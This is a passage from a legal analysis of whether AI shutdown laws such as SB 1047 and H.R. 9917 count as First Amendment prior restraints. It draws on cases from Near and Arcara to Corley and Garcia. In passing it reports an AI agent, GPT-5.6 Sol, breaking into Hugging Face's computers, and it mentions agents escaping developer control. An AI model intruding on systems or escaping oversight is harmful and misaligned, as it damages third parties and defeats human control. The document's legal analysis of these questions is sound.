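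Indiana's highest court upheld the seizure because, in its view, the state was taking the assets of a racketeering business, and it was irrelevant whether any particular book was obscene. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted that the racketeering law was not a pretext for censorship, but it still found the seizure unconstitutional. Police with probable cause may keep a single copy of a book as evidence, but they may not take a publication out of circulation entirely until both sides have had a hearing. The state could not avoid that rule by "recategorizing a pattern of obscenity violations as 'racketeering.'" The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Fort Wayne Books, Inc. v. Indiana* notes that the justices were unanimous on the seizure.

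### The argument, step by step

A developer challenging a shutdown law could put these cases together as follows.

1. A large model produces lawful speech for its users. People use it to draft letters, research political questions and write fiction. FIRE holds that the First Amendment protects this activity through the rights of the developer who designed the chatbot and the users who prompt it. The chatbot itself needs no rights. A court that rejected this premise would have no reason to consider the rest of the argument.

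2. A shutdown stops all of that speech. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality on that scale, so the order became "a de facto global shutdown", according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), a summary of an article by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein. An order directed at some users therefore cut off everyone. Under SB 1047, a full shutdown would have included everyone by definition. The final injunction in *Near* was narrower, because it at least claimed to leave the publishers free to run an inoffensive newspaper.

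3. No court has found the future outputs unprotected. No court could have, because the outputs do not exist yet. In *Vance*, a theater's past obscene films did not justify an open-ended ban on films that no court had judged. In *Fort Wayne Books*, even 39 convictions did not justify clearing the shelves before trial. Suppose that a model helps one user plan a cyberattack on Monday. On Tuesday other users will ask it for cover letters and history lessons, and Monday's incident is no evidence that those answers will be unlawful.

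4. A statute that prepares for such a shutdown and then compels it operates as the Minnesota statute did. Under H.R. 9917, a company that defied an order from the Secretary of Homeland Security would risk far larger fines than the $1,000 Near faced, and the bill does not provide for a trial before the order, as Minnesota did before a permanent injunction. Calling the new law a safety measure should matter no more than calling the old one a nuisance law did.

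The order is therefore presumptively unconstitutional. The government could try to show that the case fits one of the narrow exceptions to the rule against prior restraints, or that its procedures are good enough. *Vance* suggests that much of the dispute might depend on procedure, since the Texas law failed for lack of safeguards. H.R. 9917 has one of the flaws the Court found in Maryland's film censorship law in *Freedman*, because the company, not the government, would have to start the court case. Congress could fix that flaw and keep the power to order shutdowns, so a developer might win on this argument and later face a revised version of the law.

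The argument fits H.R. 9917 best, because that bill contains both the duty to maintain an off switch and the power to order its use. SB 1047 left any order to the courts, but *Near* and *Vance* both concerned orders from judges, so judicial involvement would not have settled the question. The argument is hardest to make against Senator Kennedy's bill, because by his account the companies would decide when to use the switch. An opponent would have to argue that requiring the switch is itself part of a system of restraint, and none of these three cases struck down a law that only required someone to be ready to stop publishing.

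### The weakest step

The fourth step is the weakest. In *Near*, *Vance* and *Fort Wayne Books*, the state was trying to stop expression. The nuisance in *Near* consisted of newspaper articles, and the offense in the other two cases was showing or selling obscene material. Hughes did consider the effect of the statute in *Near*, but he found that restraint was its "object and effect". A shutdown order that follows a break-in at another company also stops speech, but its object is to stop the break-ins.

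If stopping publications that no court has found unlawful were enough to make a rule a prior restraint, ordinary safety rules would qualify. A fire inspector who closes a printing plant because of faulty wiring has that effect, and nobody calls the fire code a prior restraint. A Lawfare article similarly argues that SB 1047's rules would not be unconstitutional "simply because they might prevent the release of frontier AI models". It uses a fire ban as its comparison, much as Justice Gorsuch later did in *Chiles*.

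The U.S. Supreme Court qualified its rule in *Fort Wayne Books*, saying that it applied "at least" where the state could prove racketeering only by overcoming the presumption that the First Amendment protects books and films. The government would not have to overcome any such presumption to prove that a model had killed ten people by interfering with a hospital's equipment. The Court also left in place the seizure of the store's nonexpressive property, and it did not decide whether a state could take a bookstore's stock after a trial. Four years later, in *Alexander*, it allowed such a forfeiture.

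A defender of the prior restraint argument could reply that a model's conduct is much harder to separate from its speech than a newspaper's faulty wiring is from what it prints. A language model could create the kind of risk that SB 1047 would have prohibited just by writing instructions for a weapon, and proof of concealment under H.R. 9917 might depend on what the model wrote. In such cases, the government would be acting at least partly because of what the model said.

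The defender could add that Indiana also had a neutral explanation. The U.S. Supreme Court believed it but still applied the special rules for books and films, because prosecutors had plainly started the case to end the sale of obscenity at the stores. This suggests that a court would look at why the Secretary issued an order, even if the statute was neutral. For instance, if the model's output had embarrassed the administration a week before the order, the company could use the timing as evidence of motive.

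A publisher whose printing plant is closed can usually find another printer, while a developer ordered to stop a model cannot simply run it somewhere else. Users could switch to another company's model, but readers in Minneapolis also had other newspapers, and Hughes did not treat that as an answer.

These replies are fairly strong when the text a model produces leads to the shutdown. They are much weaker when a developer's agent has broken into another company's computers, as GPT-5.6 Sol did at Hugging Face, because an official could establish the break-in without judging anything the model wrote for its users. The developer could still argue that disabling one capability would have been enough, but a court could accept that objection to the order's breadth without finding a prior restraint.

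## The case that a shutdown duty burdens speech only incidentally

Defenders of shutdown laws can start with *Arcara v. Cloud Books* and *Alexander v. United States*, in which the Supreme Court found no prior restraint even though the businesses sold books and films. A shutdown order that follows a break-in by an AI agent is easier to compare with these cases than with *Near*, because the government would be responding to the break-in rather than to a publication.

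### *Arcara v. Cloud Books*

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Arcara v. Cloud Books, Inc.* (1986) involved an adult bookstore in Kenmore, New York, that also had booths for watching films. In the fall of 1982, an undercover deputy sheriff saw customers performing sex acts within view of the proprietor. On at least four occasions, men offered the deputy sex for money. He reported that the management knew what was going on. The case did not concern whether any of the store's books or films were obscene.

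The district attorney, Richard Arcara, sued under a public health law that made any building used for prostitution or "lewdness" a nuisance. If he proved the nuisance, the judge had to close the building for a year "against its use for any purpose". The store replied that it had a First Amendment right to sell books there. New York's highest court agreed in 1985. It applied the *O'Brien* test and found a year's closure much broader than necessary, since a judge could have prohibited the sexual activity without stopping the book sales.

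The U.S. Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that the New York court should not have applied *O'Brien*. Burning a draft card in protest was at least arguably expressive, but the sexual activity in the store had "absolutely no element of protected expression". Burger added that the store's argument would apply to every legal penalty, because every penalty has some conceivable effect on speech. A person who has to pay damages has less money for political advertisements, and a thief in prison cannot speak in public places. If a city closed a bookstore because its owner had knowingly tolerated fire code violations, the First Amendment would not help the owner.

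Burger wrote that courts apply First Amendment scrutiny to such penalties only when "conduct with a significant expressive element" led to them, as in *O'Brien*, or when a law based on nonexpressive activity inevitably singles out people engaged in expression. His example of the second was *Minneapolis Star* (1983), in which the Court struck down a tax on large purchases of paper and ink because newspapers paid almost all of it. Prostitution expressed nothing, and New York's health law covered any kind of building, so the Court did not ask whether a shorter closure or narrower order would have been enough.

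The U.S. Supreme Court said in a footnote that the closure was not a prior restraint like the one in *Near* because the owners could sell the same books at another location, "even if such locations are difficult to find", and because the order would not be based on a decision that particular materials were forbidden. In another footnote, the Court said that owners might have a claim of selective prosecution if a district attorney used the health law as a pretext for suppressing books. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor raised the same concern in a concurrence.

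Justice Harry Blackmun dissented, joined by Justices William Brennan and Thurgood Marshall. He thought courts should consider a law's effect on speech even if the law is aimed at something else. The Court had overturned applications of ordinary laws against littering, trespass and breach of the peace when they burdened speech too heavily. The majority answered that the conduct in those cases, such as trespassing to hand out religious literature, was closely tied to expression. Blackmun would have required New York to prove that no less restrictive measure would work before it closed a bookstore. He thought arresting the customers was an obvious alternative.

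Blackmun also pointed out that the majority's theory would, paradoxically, give more protection to a store whose books incited customers to illegal sex than to one whose books had no such effect. Similarly, an AI developer might have a better First Amendment defense if its model wrote instructions for a cyberattack than if the model carried out the attack, although a model that carries out attacks could be more dangerous.

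### The sequel in New York

The case then returned to New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, where the store won again in *People ex rel. Arcara v. Cloud Books, Inc.* (1986). Chief Judge Sol Wachtler accepted the Supreme Court's reading of the First Amendment but treated it as a national minimum, and he applied the free speech guarantee in New York's own constitution. Under that guarantee, he wrote, the test "is not who is aimed at but who is hit." Closing a bookstore for a year would seriously harm the bookseller, whatever the reason for the closure.

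The state therefore had to prove that the closure was no broader than necessary. Wachtler said a prosecutor could do this by showing that other measures, such as arresting the offenders or getting an injunction against the illegal acts, had failed. Arcara had tried neither, and the court threw out his request to close the store, without dissent. It did not extend the rule to every incidental effect on speech, and agreed with O'Connor that nobody could use the Constitution to contest a reporter's arrest for a traffic violation.

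*People v Griswold*, a later New York case, cites the ruling for the proposition that the state's safeguards for speech are "far broader" than those of the First Amendment. A New York shutdown law could therefore survive a First Amendment challenge and still fail under the state constitution. The state would have to explain why it could not have suspended the accounts involved or disabled the capability that caused the trouble. That would be easier under a statute that provides a range of milder measures, as H.R. 9917 does, than under one modeled on SB 1047, which defined only a full shutdown.

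New York's decision does not bind courts in California, where the governor-elect wants to put shutdown authority into law. But California's own constitution protects free speech, and the state's judges could follow Wachtler's approach. They could also look to a 1976 California Supreme Court decision, which New York's judges cited in 1985 among cases comparing closures of bookstores and theaters to prior restraints. Those closures followed the distribution of obscene material, however, so they were closer to *Vance* than to a shutdown after a break-in. State constitutions do not limit federal law, so these arguments would not help a company that received an order under H.R. 9917.

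### *Alexander v. United States*

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Alexander v. United States* (1993) involved a much larger business, and this time the underlying crime was itself a kind of speech. Ferris Alexander had worked in adult entertainment for more than thirty years and sold magazines and videotapes through some 13 stores that took in millions of dollars a year. A federal jury convicted him of 17 obscenity offenses and three offenses under RICO, the federal racketeering law. The convictions rested on four obscene magazines and three obscene videotapes, which his stores had sold in multiple copies.

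The judge sentenced Alexander to six years in prison and fined him $100,000. RICO also requires convicted racketeers to forfeit property connected with their crimes. The jury found that he had a stake in 10 commercial properties and 31 past or present businesses, and had used them all for the racketeering. The judge ordered him to give up his wholesale and retail businesses, all their assets, and almost $9 million.

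Alexander argued that the forfeiture was a prior restraint because, like the injunction in *Near*, it shut down his future lawful speech in retaliation for past unlawful speech. Chief Justice William Rehnquist, writing for five justices, disagreed. He adopted a legal treatise's definition, under which a prior restraint has to forbid communications in advance. The injunction in *Near* did so by forbidding future publications, but the forfeiture took Alexander's property without forbidding him to say, print or sell anything. Alexander could open a new adult bookstore the next day without risking contempt of court if he had enough money that did not come from racketeering.

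The U.S. Supreme Court also reasoned that RICO treated "books, sports cars, narcotics, and cash" alike, so the government had not taken the stock because it was expressive. It noted that prosecutors had proved their case beyond a reasonable doubt before the forfeiture, whereas in *Fort Wayne Books* a judge had ordered the seizure on probable cause alone. It added that if a penalty became a prior restraint whenever it made future speech harder, courts could no longer tell prior restraints from punishments.

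Rehnquist then concluded that the forfeiture was lawful under ordinary First Amendment rules. *Arcara* allowed the closure of an expressive business as a sanction for unlawful conduct, and Alexander had conceded that the government could seize a media company that a drug cartel had bought. Selling obscene material might be expressive, but it was also a crime that the Constitution allowed Congress to punish. The Court sent the case back to the court of appeals to decide whether the forfeiture was an excessive fine under the Eighth Amendment.

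Justice Anthony Kennedy, joined by Blackmun and Justice John Paul Stevens, called the result "censorship all too real". He objected especially to the destruction of hundreds of Alexander's titles and thousands of copies that no court had found obscene, including some that the jury had examined and found not to be obscene. Kennedy distinguished *Arcara* because that closure was temporary and left the books intact, so the owners could still sell them to the public elsewhere.

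Kennedy also thought the majority's definition of a prior restraint was too narrow. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a state commission had warned booksellers that certain titles might be obscene. The commission could not punish anyone who ignored its warnings, but the Court still found a system of prior restraint. Kennedy argued that if a warning could be a prior restraint, the physical destruction of a business and its stock should be one too. In his view, RICO's aim of putting a criminal enterprise out of action resembled Minnesota's aim of suppressing a newspaper in *Near*.

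Justice David Souter agreed with the majority that the forfeiture was not a prior restraint, but he joined the part of Kennedy's dissent that would have protected the expressive materials unless a court found them obscene or otherwise unprotected. Six justices therefore rejected the prior restraint claim and four thought the First Amendment prohibited destroying the books and films, both counts including Souter.

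Kennedy's dissent helps AI developers less than its language suggests. He accepted that seizing a bookstore because of its owner's drug offenses would give little reason to suspect censorship, unless there was evidence of selective prosecution. He objected to a penalty that grew out of a speech offense. A developer could use his reasoning against a shutdown based on a model's writing, but would find it much harder to use against one based on sabotage of a power grid.

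After *Alexander*, a federal appeals court had to reconsider an earlier ruling in *Adult Video Association v. Reno*. That ruling had protected assets from forfeiture if they were invested in lawful expression by parts of a business with little or no role in the racketeering. A developer might want similar protection for the parts of an AI service that had nothing to do with an incident, but *Alexander* makes it harder to get under prior restraint doctrine.

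### Clinic protests and age checks

Unlike *Arcara* and *Alexander*, the U.S. Supreme Court case *Madsen v. Women's Health Center, Inc.* (1994) involved an order that directly restricted where or how loudly people could speak. Anti-abortion protesters at a clinic in Melbourne, Florida had blocked its doors, used bullhorns and followed staff members home, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia. A judge first ordered them not to block or interfere with access to the clinic, and later barred them from a buffer zone.

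The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the protesters' argument that the order was content-based because it restricted only people who opposed abortion. The Court reasoned that an injunction always applies to particular people, and that a judge issues it because of what they have done in a particular dispute. It also did not consider the order a prior restraint, since the judge had acted on the protesters' past conduct, not the content of their message. It still applied a somewhat stricter test than it would have for a general law, because injunctions carry a greater risk of censorship.

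Under the *Madsen* test, an injunction may "burden no more speech than necessary to serve a significant government interest". In *Madsen*, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the buffer zone on the public street but struck down several other parts of the order. It applied the same test in *Schenck v. Pro-Choice Network of Western New York* (1997) to uphold fixed buffer zones and reject floating ones. A government lawyer could cite both decisions to show that an order can restrict future speech without being a prior restraint. But the Court examined those injunctions provision by provision, and a judge who did the same with a shutdown order would have to ask whether it stopped more of the service than the incident required.

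Another argument comes from *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the U.S. Supreme Court's 2025 decision on age checks for pornographic websites. The Court reasoned that a state's power to keep obscene material from children includes the "ordinary and appropriate means" of enforcing that limit, including age checks. Adults have a right to see material that is obscene only for children, but no right to avoid proving their age. The burden on them was therefore incidental, like the burden that a ban on destroying draft cards places on a protester who wants to burn one.

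The argument applied to AI would be that if Congress can prohibit an AI system from attacking a hospital's computers, it can also require an off switch, which is an ordinary means of stopping the attack. The inconvenience to people using the same model to write letters would be incidental. The government would then have to satisfy intermediate scrutiny, which is a heavier burden than *Arcara* would impose, but it often does so.

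*Paxton* may not extend that far. The Texas law still let adults see the same material once they proved their age. The U.S. Supreme Court contrasted this "modest burden" with earlier laws that banned the material for adults and children alike, and a full shutdown is closer to a ban. The Court also relied on the long history of age checks in stores, but legislatures have no comparable history of requiring off switches for systems that produce text.

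Justice Elena Kagan argued in dissent that the Texas law deserved strict scrutiny because it burdened adults' access to protected speech on the basis of content (Howe, 2025, *Court allows Texas' law on age-verification for pornography sites*). A lawyer for the losing side argues in the article *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025) that the Court's holdings apply only to material that is harmful to minors. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* suggests that the decision may mark a broader shift, since the Court used a less stringent test than it had applied to a federal law in 2004. A court that accepted the lawyer's narrow reading could still treat a shutdown law as an incidental burden on speech, but it would have to rely on the older cases.

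### The argument for shutdown duties

Defenders of a shutdown law would start by arguing that it regulates the operation of a powerful machine. SB 1047 and H.R. 9917 both use measures of scale, not what a model writes, to decide who must have an off switch.

The defender would then argue that GPT-5.6 Sol's break-in at Hugging Face, the kind of event that leads to a shutdown, was no more a protected message than the sex acts in the Kenmore bookstore were. Under *Arcara*, a penalty for nonexpressive conduct does not call for First Amendment scrutiny just because it also interrupts lawful speech. Millions of people might be using the same model lawfully, but the bookstore's lawful sales did not change the result in *Arcara* either.

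The order also would not forbid anyone to communicate a particular idea. A developer could publish on its website anything the model might have written, and users could write it themselves. The publishers in *Near* risked jail if a judge disapproved of their next article, whereas a developer under a shutdown order would risk a penalty for running the system, whatever the system wrote. If the conditions for restarting it concerned security and not subject matter, no official would supervise future speech. The order would therefore fall outside the definition of a prior restraint in *Alexander*, even though it came before the outputs it prevented.

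A court might still apply some First Amendment review because a shutdown cuts off so many conversations. Defenders of the duty would then fall back on arguing that the burden on speech is incidental. If the court agreed, it would apply intermediate scrutiny under *Paxton* and *O'Brien*, or the slightly stricter *Madsen* test if the order named a particular company. Preventing mass deaths or attacks on critical infrastructure is clearly an important interest. The remaining dispute would be about scope, where H.R. 9917 helps the government by requiring orders to be proportionate to the incident. If suspending one account would solve the problem, an order to stop the whole model would be hard to defend under any of these tests.

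This argument is strongest for the off-switch requirement and for orders that follow physical harm or computer intrusions. It is weaker for SB 1047's ban on releasing a model that could materially enable critical harm, because the danger might lie in the information in the model's output. In *Chiles*, the Supreme Court refused to treat a restriction on a counselor's words as incidental to regulating medical treatment. California could have faced the same objection if it had tried to stop a model because of the instructions the model generated.

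### What the courts had found first

In both *Arcara* and *Alexander*, a court had to establish wrongdoing before imposing the penalty. The district attorney in *Arcara* had to prove the nuisance in court, unless the store admitted it. Alexander lost his businesses only after a jury had convicted him. Under H.R. 9917, the Secretary of Homeland Security could determine that an incident had occurred and order a shutdown the same day, and the company would have to ask a court for relief afterward. This process is closer to the seizure in *Fort Wayne Books*, although a judge signed the order in that case.

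The government could answer that *Arcara* does not depend on there having been a trial. The U.S. Supreme Court distinguished *Near* because the store could move and because the closure had nothing to do with expression, and it did not mention the trial. If a shutdown raises no First Amendment question, the company's right to a hearing comes from the general constitutional guarantee of due process, and officials can sometimes act first in an emergency. But *Alexander* treated procedure as important, and judges would probably be reluctant to let an official silence a widely used service based on mistaken facts.

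A shutdown also differs from these cases because the developer may not be to blame. Burger described the Kenmore premises as "knowingly used for lawless activities", and Alexander was a convicted racketeer. H.R. 9917's loss-of-control clause, by contrast, covers behavior that the developer did not intend, and the developer might have followed every rule. The Court classified the forfeiture in *Alexander* as a punishment for past conduct, but it would be awkward to describe a shutdown order that way when the developer may have done nothing wrong and the order's main purpose would be to prevent the next incident.

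*Arcara* offers a better comparison, because the closure there was meant to end the illegal use of the building as well as to penalize it. The New York court noted on remand that nobody claimed the owner was criminally responsible for what the customers did. A city can likewise close a building with a gas leak even if the owner is blameless. A defender of shutdown orders would do better to compare them to that kind of safety measure than to describe them as punishment.

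### A closed store and a stopped model

The other difference, whether the speaker can continue elsewhere, is harder to explain away. The owners in *Arcara* could sell the same books at another location, and Alexander could open a new store with other money. A developer under a full shutdown order could not comply by moving its model to another data center, because SB 1047's definition covered every copy under the developer's control, and a stopped model produces no output. The closest AI equivalent of the *Arcara* order would be one that closed a single data center but left the developer free to run the same model on other servers.

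The comparison with *Alexander* is weaker still. The forfeiture took Alexander's property but left him legally free to speak, so he could have sold a magazine the next day without risking a large fine. A shutdown order would leave the company its money, staff and chips but prohibit it from using them to run the model. If the model answered even one harmless question, the company could face such a fine. Rehnquist repeatedly stressed Alexander's freedom to speak, so a developer could quote his opinion against the government.

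The government could reply that the order in *Arcara* was just as absolute within the building. It would have banned any use of the premises, so the owners would have violated it by selling a single novel there. Burger's majority opinion also called the severity of the burden "dubious at best", even though the store alleged, as Blackmun noted, that changes in zoning laws prevented it from relocating. But the majority assumed that another location was legally possible, and a full shutdown removes that possibility for the model.

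A better reply is that the developer and its users, not the model, hold the First Amendment claims, and they would usually have other ways to speak. The developer could offer an earlier version, which is one of the milder steps in H.R. 9917, and users could switch to a competitor. The Commerce Department's June 2026 order applied only to Anthropic's two newest models, so someone who wanted help with a cover letter that day could have used another model.

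The argument that people can switch to another model is more convincing against some plaintiffs than others. A user who just wants a draft or an explanation would lose little by switching. A developer that regards training a model as a series of editorial choices would lose much more, because an older or rival model would reflect different choices. Telling that developer to switch would be a bit like telling an author whose novel the government has withdrawn to publish another one. A startup with only one model would have nothing to switch to. Users would also run out of alternatives if the government stopped every model above a certain level of capability.

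H.R. 9917 would at least require the company to preserve the weights. That addresses part of Kennedy's objection in *Alexander*, because the government would not destroy anything and a court could later let the model run again. A brief interruption while engineers fixed a security flaw would resemble the temporary closure in *Arcara*. An order with no end date would be harder to distinguish from a permanent ban, even if the weights were preserved.

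The availability of other models helps the government defend a shutdown order only if a court first accepts that the government stopped the model for some reason other than the content of the model's output.

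## The case that running a model is not protected speech

*Near* concerned a newspaper and *Arcara* a bookstore, and nobody in either case doubted that newspapers and books are speech. The government could try to avoid both precedents by arguing that a running model is only a machine, and that stopping it silences no one with First Amendment rights. A court that fully accepted this argument would almost certainly uphold a shutdown law.

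A developer could claim protection for the source code its engineers write, the weights that training produces, the act of running the model, and its outputs. Courts have ruled several times on code and hardly at all on the other three.

### Source code

Between 1999 and 2001, three federal appeals courts considered whether the First Amendment protects computer code. When a fourth court considered the question in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), Judge Krause compared the three earlier decisions.

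*Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999) concerned export rules that required a professor to get a license before publishing an encryption program. The Ninth Circuit distinguished source code, which programmers write and can read, from object code, the translated version that a computer runs. Two of the three judges held that source code was expressive as cryptographers used it, to state hypotheses and review one another's work. They struck down the license requirement as a prior restraint. The dissenting judge considered encryption source code a building tool. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case but never reheard it, so the opinion is not binding precedent.

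The Sixth Circuit went further in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another professor's challenge to the same rules. It held that the First Amendment protects source code in general because programmers use it to exchange ideas, much as musicians use scores that most people cannot read. The court would consider what the code does only when deciding whether the government had justified the regulation. It chose intermediate scrutiny and sent the case back without deciding whether the rules met that standard.

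In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the defendant had posted a program for unlocking encrypted DVDs. The Second Circuit held that a programmer's instructions to a computer are never protected speech, and that what a program conveys to its user may or may not be. It presumed that the First Amendment covers code, including object code, that programmers share with one another. But it upheld a federal ban on distributing programs like the defendant's, because the ban targeted their ability to make a computer decrypt a disc.

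*Defense Distributed* concerned files for 3D-printing guns. Krause rejected the idea that code is speech simply because people write it in a language. She used law professor Orin Kerr's example that robbing a bank would be a very instructive way to teach bank robbery, but the First Amendment does not protect it. Under her test, anyone claiming protection must show that the law burdens a use of code that communicates ideas. The company lost because it did not explain in its complaint what its files were or what they expressed, so the court never decided whether the First Amendment covers the files.

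Defense Distributed (2026) has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers communicative code without further proof that it is expressive. The Court requested a response from New Jersey, which the state filed on November 25 (Supreme Court docket, *Defense Distributed v. Jennifer Davenport*, 2026).

Even if the company won, its victory would not help an AI developer much against a shutdown law. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects training and inference algorithms, which people write, discuss and teach in graduate courses. But an engineer whose employer had received a shutdown order could still publish or lecture about those algorithms.

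### Weights

Mark and Scher compare weights to object code because both instruct a machine. They also compare weights to a skyscraper's structural plans. Engineers and masons use the plans to communicate, but the First Amendment does not protect the elevator shafts.

The comparison with object code is weaker than Mark and Scher suggest. They read *Bernstein* as denying protection to object code, but Krause points out that the Ninth Circuit expressed no opinion on the question because the record contained nothing about expressive uses. *Corley* presumed that the First Amendment covers object code when programmers exchange it. Researchers also study weights to learn how models work, and a researcher who sent weights to a colleague for that purpose would have a decent argument for protection under Krause's test.

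Mark and Scher also describe a broader argument for protection. Unlike a skyscraper, a language model produces language, so critics might say that nobody can separate its functional parts from its expressive parts. This argument helps the developer only if the model's outputs are protected speech.

Whether weights are protected speech matters more for a ban on publishing them than for a shutdown. A company that received an order under H.R. 9917 would have to keep its weights, and the bill would not stop its researchers from examining them.

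### Running the model

A developer runs a model by instructing its servers to calculate with the weights. Under *Corley*, instructions to a computer are not speech. Minnesota made a related argument in August 2026 while defending a ban on AI tools that create realistic nude images of identifiable people. xAI, which makes the image generator Grok Imagine, had sued to block the law.

The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) treats offering such a tool as conduct. The state argues that any speech users create with the tool does not give the company a speech interest of its own. It quotes a federal appeals court that compared a similar activity to selling lock picks for breaking into bookstores, rather than to reading the books. It also cites *Defense Distributed* as holding that code for printing guns is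 not expressive, which overstates what the Third Circuit decided.

But people also need machines to print newspapers and show films. Although operating a printing press is physical conduct, a judge who ordered Near to switch off his press because of his articles would still have imposed a prior restraint. In *Brown*, the video game case, the Supreme Court said it makes no difference whether a law restricts creating, distributing or consuming speech. If a model's answer to a question is protected speech, a court would probably treat the calculation that produces it as part of creating that speech.

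*Corley* is more useful to the government in cases about AI agents than in cases about chatbots. A chatbot's answer is addressed to a person, but an agent that breaks into a server does so largely by sending commands to computers. The government could argue that GPT-5.6 Sol's commands to Hugging Face's systems were not speech, even if its answers to ordinary users were. That argument would support the government's reason for ordering a shutdown, but it would not settle whether the government could also stop the answers.

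### Whose speech is an output?

Salib (2024), in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, argues that outputs are nobody's protected speech. Salib is a law professor at the University of Houston who also advised the Center for AI Safety, whose political arm co-sponsored SB 1047. He rules out each possible speaker:

- **The developer** is not trying to say anything in particular. It builds a system that can express almost any idea, including ideas the developer has never considered or would reject. Salib compares developers to parents, whose children's words are not the parents' own expression.
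- **The user** wants something new from the model. Someone who asks another person a question is not the author of the answer, and the same is true of someone who prompts a chatbot.
- **The model** has no First Amendment rights, which under current law belong only to humans within the legal or territorial reach of the United States.
- **The company** has speech rights only because the people behind it do, so its ownership of the model cannot turn outputs into protected speech.

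An article in Lawfare describes other arguments for a similar conclusion. Mackenzie Austin and Max Levy argue that outputs lack "speech certainty" because no human speaker knows what a model will output as it generates it. David Atkinson, Jena Hwang and Jacob Morrison argue that models do not intend to communicate and therefore produce no speech.

Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argue the opposite in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023): outputs will often be the developer's speech, and users have their own rights to receive information and to create speech with a model. The website *Is AI Chatbot Output Protected Speech Under the First Amendment?* quotes their comparison of AI programs to cameras and recorders, which the First Amendment protects as tools for making speech.

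Volokh expanded on the developer's claim in Lawfare in 2024. He argues that an AI company selects training data and fine-tunes its model with human input in much the same way that a newspaper's owner sets its editorial direction by hiring reporters and creating workplace procedures. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, cites *Hurley* (1995), in which the Supreme Court protected the organizers of a Boston parade. The Court held that speakers can combine many voices and lack a particular message without losing protection.

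*Hurley*, which protected parade organizers even though their parade had no particular message, is a problem for Salib's argument that developers convey nothing in particular. But parade organizers can see who is marching, whereas a developer does not read most of a model's outputs before users do. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media moderation, Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned whether a company makes an expressive choice at all when it leaves decisions about content to an AI tool.

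A developer's claim to speech protection is strongest when the developer has deliberately shaped what the model writes, for instance by training it to refuse certain requests. The claim is weakest when nobody expected the output, as with loss of control under H.R. 9917, which is unintended by definition.

The strength of the user's claim to be speaking also depends on how they use the model. A user who tells a model what to put in a letter, edits the draft and sends it is plainly speaking, but Salib says that one who asks for an explanation of the tax code is mostly listening. Mark and Scher accept that a user has less control over an image generator than a painter has over a brush, but they doubt that courts would deny protection because a tool is unpredictable.

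*A Free Speech Dilemma* (Mwafulirwa, 2026) proposes that courts decide the question on evidence, such as whether human prompts meaningfully shape the results and whether the system operates independently of human instruction. Mwafulirwa thinks today's chatbots still have an unbroken link to humans. The answer might be different for an agent that had escaped its developer's control.

Salib accepts that people can use model outputs to compose their own speech, and he would apply intermediate First Amendment scrutiny to laws that burden this use. He also accepts that people have an interest in reading outputs, but thinks a "legitimate" and "bona fide" government interest is enough to override it. So even on his account, a court would give a shutdown law somewhat more scrutiny than a building code.

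### *Garcia* and the xAI cases

The best-known ruling on outputs is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Megan Garcia sued the maker of the Character.AI chatbots after the suicide of her teenage son, who had talked with one of them. The company asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case. One of its arguments, according to AEI's *Free speech or culpable conduct*, was that a victory for Garcia would violate other users' right to receive speech, partly because she wanted the court to order changes to the chatbots.

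Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. She was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage", according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia. The company had compared its chatbots to other media that the First Amendment protects, but she objected that it failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech", Courthouse News reported. She did not rule that the output was unprotected, and she held that the company could assert its users' right to receive the chatbots' "speech". FIRE argued in a brief that her decision broke with a tradition of applying the First Amendment to new media. The parties later settled, so no higher court decided the question.

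On September 4, 2026, Judge Donovan Frank refused to block Minnesota's ban while xAI's lawsuit continues. His main reasons were that xAI had waited almost three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. He did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, and xAI appealed the same day. MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce antinudification app law over xAI objection* (2026) quotes him as saying that the constitutional issues "are complex".

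Minnesota had also argued that xAI could not rely on its users' rights. The company says it prohibits users from making nude images of real people, so the state contended that xAI's interests conflicted with those of users who wanted to make them. That argument would be much weaker against a developer challenging a full shutdown, because the developer and its users would both want the model back.

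xAI has made broader claims in Colorado, where it sued in April 2026 over a law on algorithmic discrimination. It argued that developing an AI model is an "expressive act", according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* reports that xAI also accused the state of burdening users' speech rights. Its challenge to California's training-data law, which concerns disclosure, has gone to the Ninth Circuit, according to IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta*. None of these suits appears to have produced a ruling on whether a model's outputs are protected speech.

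### The right to receive information

Users could challenge a shutdown even if neither the model nor its developer had speech rights, because the First Amendment also protects people who want to read or listen. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court considered a federal law that required the Post Office to hold mail from abroad that officials considered communist propaganda, and to deliver it only if the addressee returned a card requesting it. The foreign senders had no clear First Amendment rights, but the Court struck down the law because it burdened the Americans who had to ask for their mail.

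Mark and Scher call listeners' rights "perhaps the most compelling argument" for protecting outputs. They cite Volokh's observation that the Court has protected the speech of foreign propagandists and even the dead because listeners benefit. Bassini, in *Speech without a Speaker*, also looks to the right to receive information as a basis for protecting outputs with no human speaker.

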